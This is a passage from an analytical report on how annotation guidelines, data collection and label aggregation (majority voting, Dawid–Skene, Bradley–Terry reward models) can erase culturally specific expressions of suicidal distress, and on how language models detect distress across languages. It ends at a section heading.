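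Dzafic and colleagues used models more narrowly. When their two researchers agreed on whether a Turkish post contained suicidal thoughts but chose different specific labels, ChatGPT and Gemini helped break the tie. This left 380 posts unresolved, and for each one the team picked one of the two human labels at random. When the researchers disagreed about whether suicidal thoughts were present, the team considered the question too sensitive for a model and asked the human expert. This keeps people in charge of the most important decision, but the expert never sees a post that both researchers misread in the same way.

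### Does stigma or the law affect labels?

Attempting suicide is a crime in some countries and a source of deep shame in many more. This plausibly affects how annotators there label messages, but no known study has tested it, and even the direction of any effect is unclear.

An annotator who regards suicide as a disgrace might hesitate to attribute suicidal thoughts to a respectable widow, and label her message as grief. One who fears that a crisis label could send the police to someone's home might do the same. Both would add missed crises to the labels, while an annotator who finds any mention of suicide shocking might add false alarms by marking passing remarks as emergencies.

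The law could also affect labels through the annotation instructions. Parrish and colleagues' raters had to judge whether a reply encouraged harm or acts that are illegal under local law. If a crisis-labelling project used this wording in a country where suicide attempts are illegal, its annotators could record an offence instead of a danger. Comparing labels for the same messages before and after a country repeals such a law would help separate the law's effect from that of stigma, which is likely to outlast it.

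## How do guidelines and data collection leave some expressions out?

Before annotators see any messages, the people building the data set decide where to collect them, what counts as suicidal, how much annotators may infer beyond what a message states, and how to handle doubtful cases. Any of these decisions can exclude an unfamiliar expression or fix its label in advance, and even an annotator who knows the expression well cannot change that. No known study has counted how many idioms of distress a data set loses this way. But several teams have published their rules, so readers can work out what would happen to a particular expression under them.

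### Choosing which messages to collect

Messages from people in crisis are rare, so researchers seldom label a random sample and instead search where they expect to find distress. Dzafic and colleagues, whose two Turkish annotators often disagreed, took their posts from six topics on Ekşi Sözlük, including "suicide", "thinking of suicide" and whether one would prefer never to have existed. About 69% of the posts were labeled as indicating suicidal thoughts. That share is very high, but every author had chosen to write under a heading about suicide or not existing. If someone wrote under a topic about mothers that they wanted to be with their mother again, the corpus would not include the post.

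Keyword searches also miss unfamiliar idioms. A search for "suicide" or "want to die" won't find a Malian woman who writes that she has *dusukasi*, unless she also uses one of those phrases.

Data collection does more damage than leaving an expression out when a team takes its examples of ordinary messages from a separate source. Dzafic and colleagues examined three popular English data sets and found that people had labelled only one of them. In the largest, 116,037 posts count as suicidal because they come from Reddit's SuicideWatch forum, and the same number count as non-suicidal because they come from a forum for teenagers. If a teenager hints at suicide in the second forum, the post is labelled non-suicidal, and a model trained on the data may learn that the expression is harmless.

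To test the labels, the team ran two ready-made suicide classifiers on the data. Both reached F1 scores of about 97% on this largest set, but only 55% and 16% on the set that psychiatrists had labelled. They also did poorly (45% and 60%) on the third set, which again used forums as labels, partly because they flagged many posts from a depression forum as suicidal. Dzafic and colleagues concluded that such classifiers learn to recognise which forum a post came from, although the third set fits that explanation less well. This evidence is indirect because the team did not relabel any of the English posts by hand. The low scores on the psychiatrists' set may also have another cause. That set has one label for each of its 500 authors, and if every post inherits its author's label, a suicidal person's posts about everyday matters count as suicidal, and no classifier could score well on those.

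Hospital records can also leave expressions out, even though a clinician has usually spoken to the patient. Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022) built the *ScAN* data set from 12,759 notes about 697 stays at a Boston medical centre. They chose stays whose billing codes recorded suicidal behaviour or an emergency that might have been self-inflicted. They cite an earlier study in which billing codes captured only 3% of the suicidal ideation that clinicians had described in their notes. A patient whose clinician did not recognise an idiom as suicidal would probably have had no such code, and so would not be in the data.

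Rawat and colleagues added 1,800 other stays as examples without suicidal behaviour to give their model more ordinary cases. The paper does not describe anyone annotating those notes. If codes miss as much ideation as the earlier study found, some of the 1,800 patients may have had suicidal thoughts.

Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Labels*, used the Boston data as a case study of how such choices shape labels. They found that 70% of the patients were White and 92% spoke English. Among the 486 admissions with usable demographic records, 22 were of Black patients, 18 of Hispanic or Latino patients and 9 of Asian patients. These groups are too small to check whether the labels work equally well for them.

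Even a grammatical filter can remove some ways of speaking. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal* (Buyanov, Yaskova and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 57,810 Russian texts, meant to help volunteers who search social media for people at risk. When sampling texts, the team excluded those in foreign languages and looked for first-person pronouns, which helps to keep out news and gossip. But Russian verb endings often make the pronoun unnecessary. *Ustala. Khochu k mame* ("Tired. Want to be with Mum") is a natural sentence without one. The annotation guidelines would have accepted it, because they allow other signs that a text is about its author, but annotators never see the texts that the filter removes. The filter didn't remove every text of this kind, since at least one quoted from the dataset has no first-person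 pronoun.

### What the definition requires

A message that reaches the annotators must still fit a definition of crisis to be labelled as one. The clearest clinical definitions are in *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models detect suicidal thoughts, self-harm and several kinds of abuse. Mental health professionals labelled 1,020 posts from Reddit forums on these subjects and on mental health in general. Their instructions define a crisis as a situation in which the writer risks serious harm and may need professional help, and exclude emotional distress "without urgency or severity".

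The instructions define passive ideation fairly broadly, including phrases that don't mention death, such as "want to disappear" and "can't go on". This gives some protection to English speakers who express themselves indirectly. But the instructions give no equivalents from other cultures, so an annotator who met "I am ready to go" would have to decide whether it was close enough to the English examples.

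The team says that its two categories follow the Columbia scale, but it separates passive from active ideation differently. It assigns the scale's first three levels to passive ideation, although people at the second and third levels are thinking of ending their lives. It also counts any mention of a method as active ideation, so a post at the third level fits both categories. If a developer combined this data set with one that follows the scale more closely, the same sentence could be labelled passive in one and active in the other.

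Even with clinical definitions, it was hard to tell which posts fell outside "crisis". In the second of three practice rounds, two experts agreed well about suicidal ideation (a kappa of 0.81) but much less about which posts contained no crisis (0.46). These figures are rough because each round had only 60 posts.

Dzafic and colleagues set a stricter test. Their "positive" label requires unequivocal suicidal thoughts, and neutral posts are labeled "other". Indirect expressions are unlikely to fit the "positive" label easily, and some may be useful to speakers because they are equivocal. A woman who says "I am going to go" can see how her listener reacts before saying more.

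By contrast, Rawat and colleagues counted any "indication" that a patient wanted to take their own life or harm themselves. One of their examples of ideation is a patient who was tearful and very upset to still be alive. The quoted note doesn't mention her stating an intention, but under the looser wording, the annotator could count what the clinician had seen.

### What annotators may infer

Of these schemes, the Russian guidelines are the strictest about inference. Buyanov and colleagues gave annotators 33 classes of warning sign, from suicidal intentions to debt, and 12 classes of protective sign, such as plans for the future. Annotators had to judge only by the class descriptions and were not allowed to interpret a text or rely on "perceived context". In one example, a writer says that all their plans, favourite books and favourite music were connected with a certain man. Annotators were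 not supposed to assume a painful breakup, though most readers would suspect one, because the text does not state that the relationship ended.

Three other rules matter for idioms. Annotators had to mark a text as irrelevant if it didn't concern its author, such as a remark about people in general, or if a metaphor, comparison or allusion made its class unclear. They also had to mark messages in a foreign language as unrelated to suicide.

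Such rules are meant to keep labels consistent. In trial rounds, before any corrections, agreement on the warning signs was low, with an alpha of 0.39. The guidelines' author approved 95% of one newcomer's labels in a sample but only 55% of another's. Annotators could read "My hands are shaking like a drunkard's" as a sign of alcohol problems, fear or physical illness, and many defended their choices when the team discussed disagreements with them. With eight paid annotators and more than 50,000 texts, the team couldn't discuss every sentence.

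The rules would not exclude every idiom, because the classes are broad. "Thinking too much" could count as anxiety or obsessive thoughts, and "my family would be better off without me" as a feeling of worthlessness. Plainly worded hopelessness, emptiness or exhaustion also fits a class. But "I am going to go" doesn't mention a feeling, so it would probably be labelled irrelevant. A heavy chest might be labelled as a physical illness, which is on the list of warning signs but would mislead a volunteer about what is happening. "Every traveller tires of the road in the end" would be excluded both because it is a metaphor and because it isn't about a particular person.

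Under the foreign-language rule, annotators label messages in other languages as unrelated to suicide, even when they can't read them and so have no information about the writer's risk. Many people in Russia also speak Tatar, Chechen or another language, and may turn to it when they are most upset. The sampling filter should have removed most such texts already, but any that remained would train a model to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of safety.

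It is hard to tell how much the rules improved consistency. Agreement on the warning signs was higher in the final test set, at 0.54, but different people had labelled different texts. When the team looked for texts that were hard for its model to learn, "irrelevant" was the most common label among them, and annotators had to recheck most of the texts with that label.

Literal rules are still useful because they stop annotators from reading stereotypes into a message, but they work best for people who say what they mean in the words the guidelines expect.

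### Implicit words and surrounding conversation

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for expressions that a plain keyword search would miss. They collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese groups about suicide on Telegram, a messaging service. A language model proposed words that might signal suicidal or depressive feelings, and two psychology experts removed the false ones. Of the 3,508 entries that remained, 1,366 are implicit, including slang, abbreviations and euphemisms. For example, "leave" can mean to die, and *zisha*, a clay used for teapots, sounds like the Chinese word for suicide.

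People also talk about leaving when they are only going home, so the annotators needed more than the word itself. The researchers gave them up to about 30 surrounding messages from the same hour, and any earlier messages that people were replying to. One user speaks openly of death and suicide, but a friend's reply shows that she has just lost a game. Experts considered her at low risk. Another user uses seemingly harmless words, including "leave", but the surrounding conversation shows a lasting sense that life has no meaning, and the experts considered that user at high risk.

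Wang and colleagues report that 37.6% of high-risk conversations contained only implicit signals. This probably overstates the share, because their analysis used a smaller list of 390 implicit words and 52 explicit ones. A conversation could have contained one of the roughly 2,000 explicit words on the full list and still counted as implicit.

On average, context made less difference than it did in those two conversations. When the researchers gave language models a few worked examples and then only the suspicious message, GPT-5's F1 score fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76.4% to 73.4%. Some smaller models improved. Most messages on the list are apparently clear enough alone, but the conversation reverses the meaning of a few.

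The method can also miss expressions. The experts could reject the model's proposals, but the paper does not describe them adding expressions the model had overlooked. The groups were about suicide, so much of the list is code shared by people who know that is the subject. It may not help an annotator recognize distress in a grandmother who complains to her family about her chest. The team also deleted emojis and all messages shorter than three characters, a rule that would remove complete two-character Chinese statements such as *lei le* ("I'm tired").

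### What happens to "unsure"

Some annotators can record their doubt, but the people who train the model may then discard it. The annotator of the Boston notes could mark a passage about self-harm as a suicide attempt, as not an attempt, or as "unsure" when the notes left the patient's intent unclear. The annotator marked 14,815 passages as attempts, 170 as not attempts and 2,738 as "unsure". For modelling, Rawat and colleagues merged the last two groups into one class, which was therefore 94% "unsure".

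They did this because a model can learn little from 170 examples, and because the experts they consulted said that patients in both groups usually go home after their stay, since there is no solid evidence of an attempt. That makes sense for predicting what a hospital will do, but a chatbot should probably respond differently to someone whose injury was certainly an accident than to someone whose intentions nobody could establish.

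Garg and colleagues argue that the merger erases a real difference. They found words such as "may" or "unclear" near 17.1% of the "unsure" passages, compared with 1.7% in one category of intentional acts. A stricter method, which checked whether such words applied to the passage itself, found uncertainty in no more than 1% of any category, which weakens this evidence. The labels' definitions support the argument better, because "not an attempt" and "impossible to tell" are different findings.

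They also predict that a model trained on the merged class would handle uncertain cases badly, but they did not train one. Rawat and colleagues' model classified 253 of the 451 merged-class paragraphs in the test as attempts and only 118 correctly. These results do not suggest that it simply dismissed uncertain cases. Nearly all of the 451 were "unsure", so nobody knows how many of the 253 counted as errors were real attempts.

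The "unsure" label applied only to suicide attempts. For suicidal thoughts, the annotator could choose "positive" or "negative", or leave the sentence unlabelled. If clinicians' notes are vaguer about patients who speak through an interpreter, merging labels would affect those patients more, but a sample in which 92% spoke English is poorly suited to testing this.

For the clinicians' Reddit data, Byun and colleagues told annotators to avoid assigning a crisis label without clear indicators. Posts with no crisis label count as "no crisis", so an unclear post gets the same label as one that shows no crisis. A psychologist later reviewed 131 of the 600 test posts because the clinicians' labels differed from those of two language models. An idiom that the clinician and both models overlooked would not have prompted a review.

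Other teams discard cases on which their labelers disagree. Wang and colleagues dropped conversations on which their human annotators could not reach a majority. When they had 17 language models label 11,189 conversations, they set aside the 36.1% that fell short of two-thirds agreement among the models that answered. Such exclusions affect some labels more than others. Byun and colleagues used three language models to label a larger training set, then made a stricter version that kept only posts on which all three agreed. The stricter version had 32% fewer passive ideation labels than the version that required two models to agree, but only 12% fewer "no crisis" labels. Part of the difference arises because the models had more chances to disagree on posts with several labels.

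### One message under six schemes

The table shows the result of applying each team's published rules to the invented message from the bereaved user who is so tired and only wants to be with their mother again. None of the teams labelled this message themselves, and a real annotator might apply the rules differently.

| Data set | Would it include the message? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital notes | Only if the stay had one of the chosen billing codes and a clinician wrote the remark down | None, unless the annotator saw an "indication" of suicidal thoughts |
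| Russian social media | Possibly, if the wording included "I" or "my" | Fatigue and the death of a loved one, but not thoughts about death |
| Turkish discussion site | Only under one of the six topics | "Other", or perhaps "positive" under the topic for possible suicide notes |
| Reddit posts labelled by forum | Only if it appeared in one of the two forums | Suicidal in SuicideWatch, non-suicidal in the teenagers' forum |
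| Chinese group chats | Only in a group about suicide, and near a word on the list | Depressive emotion, or suicidal ideation if nearby messages spoke of dying |
| Reddit posts labelled by clinicians | Only if it appeared in one of the chosen forums | "No crisis", or passive ideation if "so tired" seemed equivalent to "can't go on" |

An annotator using the Russian scheme could also label the wish to be with the mother as one of its protective signs, which include a desire for love and warm relationships. Words that might signal a wish to die would then count as a reason for less concern.

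## What happens to a minority reading when labels are combined?

Most projects collect several labels for each message and combine them into one, usually by majority vote. If few annotators recognise an idiom of distress, this step can remove their reading from the data even when they are right. No known study has measured how often this happens to crisis labels, but a worked example with invented numbers shows how large the loss could be.

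### Majority voting

Suppose that people in the bereaved user's community often say they want to be with a dead relative when they mean that they want to die, and that this user means it. One annotator in five is an insider, who shares the user's frame and recognises the meaning 90% of the time. The rest are outsiders, who recognise it 10% of the time. An annotator picked at random then recognises it with probability

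0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If five randomly picked annotators label the message independently, a majority of them call it a crisis about 11% of the time. With five insiders, a majority would do so 99% of the time. Majority voting among random annotators does worse than asking just one of them, who would be right 26% of the time.

Putting exactly one insider on every panel, instead of choosing panels at random, lowers the share of panels that adopt the insiders' reading from 11% to about 5%. A lone insider needs at least two outsiders to agree. Random panels sometimes include two or more insiders, and those panels account for four fifths of the cases where the insiders' reading wins.

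The simplest remedy is to require fewer flags. In the table, each annotator also flags a harmless message 5% of the time by mistake.

| Flags needed, out of five | Crisis idiom labelled a crisis | Harmless message labelled a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 11% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 39% | 2% |
| 1 | 78% | 23% |

If a project labelled 100 of these crisis messages and 9,900 harmless ones, majority voting would find 11 crises and raise about 11 false alarms. Treating a message as a crisis if any annotator flagged it would find 78 crises and raise about 2,240 false alarms.

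Majority votes in real data can also hide many warnings. In the chatbot-safety ratings that Aroyo and colleagues collected, a large American crowd and a company expert both labelled 350 conversations. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so the gap may partly reflect company policy and does not prove that the crowd was wrong.

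### Why more labels don't help

More labels correct random errors. If every annotator recognised a message 70% of the time and missed it otherwise through tiredness or haste, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. With the idiom, adding annotators from the same pool makes the majority less accurate, because most of them make the same mistake for the same reason. The majority is right 11% of the time with five annotators, 4% with 11 and 0.5% with 25.

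Keeping every vote avoids this decline but does not correct the error. With five votes, the share of annotators who see a crisis is typically within 20 percentage points of 26%, and with 500 it is within two points. The larger sample measures this pool's opinion more precisely, but the estimate never approaches the insiders' 90%.

Shared mistakes also raise agreement. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project to mark names in text where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

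### Weighting annotators by reliability

A more sophisticated approach gives some annotators more influence than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. In a typical version, the computer starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates from these labels how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, then uses the estimates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability that an item belongs to category k is proportional to

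π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

where π(k) is the share of items in category k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the chance that the first annotator gives the label they gave, y₁, if k is the truth.

The method can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, and the third, who is more accurate, chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the first two annotators mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1. The method therefore gives category 1 a probability of 11%.

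The method may not help an insider who reads an idiom correctly, because it estimates their reliability from labels that outsiders dominate. Suppose one insider and four outsiders label 100 plainly worded crises, 100 crises expressed through the idiom and 800 harmless messages. All five catch 95% of the plain crises and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless messages. The initial majority vote labels nearly all the idiom messages "no crisis", so the insider's correct flags count as false alarms and raise their estimated false-alarm rate to about 14%, compared with 6% for each outsider. When only the insider flags a message, the formula puts its probability of being a crisis below 1 in 10,000.

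The low rating weakens the minority reading, but the method's main assumption, that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, weakens it more. Under this assumption, four outsiders who miss an idiom for the same reason count as four separate pieces of evidence against the minority reading.

Dawid–Skene can look encouraging in tests where annotators make their mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated such annotators and found that the method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, which is the more worrying pattern in crisis labelling. The simulation also tested a simpler rule that weights annotators by how often they match the consensus.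 With three votes per item, the consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, and the rule barely reduced the weight of annotators who were deliberately wrong.

Developers can protect chosen annotators' labels when combining them with others. *VGGSounder* (2025), a data set of labelled video clips, held the labels of a trusted subset fixed and started from a strong assumption that its in-house experts were accurate. A crisis-labelling project could do this for insiders, but it would have to decide in advance whom to trust and make sure its trusted subset contained the idiom.

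Another correction adjusts the combined labels so that each group has the same share of positives. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes how to apply this to either majority voting or Dawid–Skene. It would stop a community from appearing to have almost no crises. However, it doesn't ensure that the right messages are flagged. Real rates also differ between groups, as they do between refugees and other immigrants in Ontario.

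### From votes to rewards

Preference data can lose a minority reading without any vote. Recall the two replies to the bereaved user: A offers condolences, and B asks about suicide and gives a helpline. Suppose that annotators choose B whenever they recognise the idiom, so that 26% choose it. The formula that turns choices into reward scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model, then gives

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.26 / 0.74) ≈ −1.05

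More comparisons from the same pool only make this gap more exact.

Training can turn a modest gap between two replies' scores into near-certainty that the chatbot will give the higher-scoring one. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high-scoring replies and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the chatbot can give only reply A or reply B, and starts out equally likely to give either, full training makes the odds of A over B equal to exp(1.05/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot gives reply B 26% of the time, matching the annotators. When β is 0.1, it gives reply B about once in 35,000 conversations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse" and describes it as a way training amplifies majority views.

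Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators differ in ways missing from the reward model's input, Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average chance that annotators prefer it to each alternative. In their illustration, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

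Borda count does not reflect how bad each side finds a reply, because the comparisons record only which reply each annotator preferred. If the 74% who choose A find B slightly tactless, a loss of 1 point, while the other 26% find A dangerous, a loss of 10, then B is better on average, with a loss of 0.74 against 2.6 for A. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to annotators' numerical scores would recover this average. A developer could therefore preserve some of the minority's concern by asking annotators how bad each reply is, provided they use the scale in similar ways.

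Annotators often disagree about real chatbot replies. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two data sets that had published only combined votes. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs of replies in one and 24% in the other, whose public version had left out the pairs with high disagreement. In many projects, disagreement can't be recovered, because major public preference data sets either used one annotator per item or kept only a consensus label (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025).

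When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models, the gap between the scores for two replies was about as wide when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply. These models identified the annotators' preferred reply as accurately as the standard ones (about 66% of the time on the first data set) and were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. On a measure of that ability where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the result rose from 0.46 to 0.62, which is still too low for a developer to rely on the models to find every disputed crisis reply.

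Some of the conflict comes from making annotators choose one best reply. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79% of prompts, choosing the best answer discarded at least one other answer that a majority found acceptable. An outsider who prefers A might still accept B, or a third reply that offers condolences and then gently asks about suicide. Asking annotators whether each reply is acceptable would reveal this.

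### Keeping the disagreement

An alternative to a combined label is to record the distribution of labels, such as "one of five annotators saw a crisis", and train the model to predict it. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a competition on this in 2025, using data on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that the three best systems predicted each annotator's label first and then added up the predictions. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system greatly, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model gained from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity.

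Predicting individual annotators' labels is hard, however. On the irony data, which came from 506 annotators and covered nine languages, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict a new annotator's labels.

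A distribution of crisis labels alone also doesn't show who gave each label. A score of 0.26 might mean that a few insiders recognised a definite wish to die, or that everyone found the message slightly worrying. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) keeps track of who gave each label by predicting each annotator's labels separately within one model, which matched or beat ordinary models on seven subjective tasks. Aquilina and colleagues, whose Reddit experiment kept a separate label for each community, note that this practice is almost absent from data sets on mental distress.

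Developers could likewise train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. In the invented example, a model trained only on insiders would score B about 2.2 above A, reversing the pooled result. A computer can also group annotators by their pattern of choices instead of their demographics, but this requires more than pairwise comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that annotators must rank at least three replies. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied such pluralistic methods to widely available chatbots.

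### Choosing whose reading counts

A developer who keeps separate readings must still decide which one the chatbot should follow. In "jury learning", a model predicts how individual annotators would vote, and the developer chooses the mix of people on the jury. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports that changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

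With the invented numbers, a jury of three insiders and two outsiders recognises the idiom 78% of the time by majority vote. Counting any single flag achieves the same rate, but it wrongly flags a harmless message 23% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the jury. This result depends on knowing the user's community and on insiders reading the idiom much better than outsiders. In the Reddit experiment the insiders' advantage was small, so a jury would usually gain far less. It would be most useful for particular expressions that insiders are known to read differently.

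Weighting groups of annotators to match the census corrects for a skewed pool, but a community that makes up 2% of the population still has only 2% of the influence. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses this method after estimating how preferences vary by age, ethnicity and politics. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) found that choosing which annotators label each item represents minority opinions better and requires fewer labels, provided that many annotators are available.

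Annotators can also talk before they vote, so an insider could explain the idiom to four outsiders, who might then change their labels. Munir and colleagues describe a study of hate speech in conflict zones in which disagreement reached 71%. They argue that only discussion among local experts could resolve it, by bringing out the missing context. Discussion can also pressure a lone insider to agree, especially if the others are senior or the project rewards consensus, so annotators should record their labels and reasons beforehand.

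### Setting a threshold by the cost of a miss

However a developer combines the labels, someone must decide how much evidence is enough to act. If a miss does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, acting causes less expected harm when the probability of a crisis is above

F / (F + M)

If missing a crisis is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is a 1/11 probability of crisis, or about 9%. By this standard, majority voting requires far too much evidence.

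The probability of a crisis depends on who flagged the message, so one vote in five does not mean a 20% chance. Suppose that 1% of messages are crises expressed through the idiom, the rest are harmless, and one insider and four outsiders label each message. If exactly one annotator flags a message, the probability of a crisis is about 3% when nobody knows who flagged it, 13% when it was the insider, and only 0.2% when it was an outsider. If the chatbot should act only when the probability is at least 9%, it should act on a single flag only when the insider gave it. A developer who kept the vote count but discarded the annotators' identities could not identify those cases.

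The right threshold also depends on what the chatbot does next. Showing a helpline banner does little harm to a mourner. If missing a crisis is 50 times as harmful as showing an unnecessary banner, the threshold falls to 2%, and even the anonymous flag is enough to justify the banner. Ending the conversation does more harm, so it needs stronger evidence.

### When the minority is wrong

Some annotators disagree because they lose concentration, misunderstand instructions or click the wrong button, so methods that protect minority readings can also protect mistakes. Zhang and colleagues traced between 14% and 24% of the diverging preferences they examined to errors in the chatbots' replies, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious. Most of the rest concerned length, format and other matters of taste. Their data therefore don't suggest that most disagreements about chatbot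 replies reflect culture.

Much of the case for preserving disagreement comes from tasks such as judging offensive language, where two people can both be right. Crisis labels are different because they concern a fact, namely whether the user is thinking about suicide. Annotators' readings are evidence about that fact, and a developer should preserve the insider's reading because it may be better evidence, rather than because every view deserves equal weight. People can more reasonably disagree about the quality of a reply. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging psychiatrists' ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

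Counting who disagrees with the majority is not enough to separate error from a minority reading. Aroyo and colleagues identified careless raters by signs such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether annotators behave as if they share one truth or have consistent individual interpretations. A consistent interpretation can still be wrong, so the test could identify a recurring minority reading without showing that it is correct.

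A project can also ask annotators to explain their labels. For VariErr, one of the data sets in the 2025 competition, four annotators did this and later judged whether each explanation was valid. For crisis labels, a project could show the insider the same message again some weeks later and ask other insiders to label it independently. A slip would probably not recur. If several insiders flag the message and give the same meaning for the phrase, the project has good reason to check the phrase with people who use it before letting outsiders outvote the insiders.

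## Do today's models misread distress in other languages and cultures?

Language models make more mistakes about distress in some languages than in English, but for the larger models the gap is usually less than ten percentage points. Most tests covered depression, mood or stigma, and many used models that developers have since replaced. No known study has tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the same crisis messages in several languages, and no result shows that biased labels caused the errors.

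### The same posts in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o (released in 2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025) the same material in English and Chinese. They began with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma. One includes an item on whether seeing a therapist would make the respondent feel inferior. On its scale of 1 to 5, where a higher score means more stigma, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Qwen3 shifted less, averaging 2.41 in Chinese and 2.20 in English, and on one other questionnaire it did not shift at all.

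Xu and Hu added two practical tasks because a questionnaire score does not show how a model would treat a user. In one, the models read conversations about an invented person with mental health difficulties and decided whether each one was stigmatising. In the other, they rated the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Passive suicidal thoughts counted as moderate and clear suicidal ideation as severe.

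| Measure | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatising conversations caught (recall) | 46.6% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 94.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Depression rated too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Depression rated too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

Both models missed more of the stigmatising conversations in Chinese than in English, though their flags were about as reliable. The increase was small compared with the share they already missed in English, where GPT-4o overlooked more than half.

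The models also underrated depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English. The downward shift in Chinese was greatest for moderate and severe posts, which include those that mention suicidal thoughts. Even so, both models overrated posts more often than they underrated them in either language, much as most models overestimated mild distress in the Reddit experiment.

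The false alarms suggest that the two models changed in different ways between English and Chinese. GPT-4o missed more posts in Chinese but had fewer false alarms, as it would with a higher threshold. It overrated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese. Qwen3 also missed more posts in Chinese, but it had just as many false alarms, with 36 posts overrated only in English and 36 only in Chinese.

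The Chinese posts were machine translations of English ones, so the experiment tests the language but not Chinese ways of expressing distress, such as describing a tight chest instead of despair. The correct answers also came from the English posts, so if the translation softened a post, a lower rating could be right for the Chinese text. When Xu and Hu repeated the depression task with a different translator, Qwen3's gap remained (33 posts rated too low only in Chinese, 10 only in English), but GPT-4o's shrank to 24 against 15. That check used fewer repetitions, but it suggests that some of GPT-4o's extra misses in Chinese came from the first translator's wording.

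### When translation hides danger

*Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* used GPT-4 to translate all 452 posts in its Korean benchmark into English and kept the experts' labels. Those labels grade harm to readers, so a miss means that a model let dangerous content through. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 caught 62% of the posts in the most serious category, illegal content, in Korean and 32% in English translation. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 59% to 13%.

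GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the translations at about 79 out of 100 on average, a level at which most of the meaning survives. But when the researchers checked 111 illegal or harmful posts themselves, they found 30 errors in abbreviations, slang and other coded terms, which people use to get past moderators. One translation turned a coded post about suicide into a request for someone to handle "delivery and sales". A developer who translates every message into English before scoring it would lose some of the words most important for detecting a crisis.

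Training a model on the local language does not necessarily solve the problem. Clova X, which a Korean company trained on Korean, caught more of the harmful content than GPT-4 did but had a lower F1 score, so it must have raised more false alarms.

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on eight data sets about depression or suicidal ideation, originally written in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish or Thai. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.95. The scores fell when the researchers translated the posts into English and back.

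Those losses need checking. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on each of the eight data sets and Claude exactly 0.06. It is hard to see why unrelated data sets would all produce the same loss, and equal losses do not fit the paper's conclusion that performance fell more in Spanish and Arabic than in other languages. Readers also cannot tell from F1 scores whether misses or false alarms increased.

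### When translation helps

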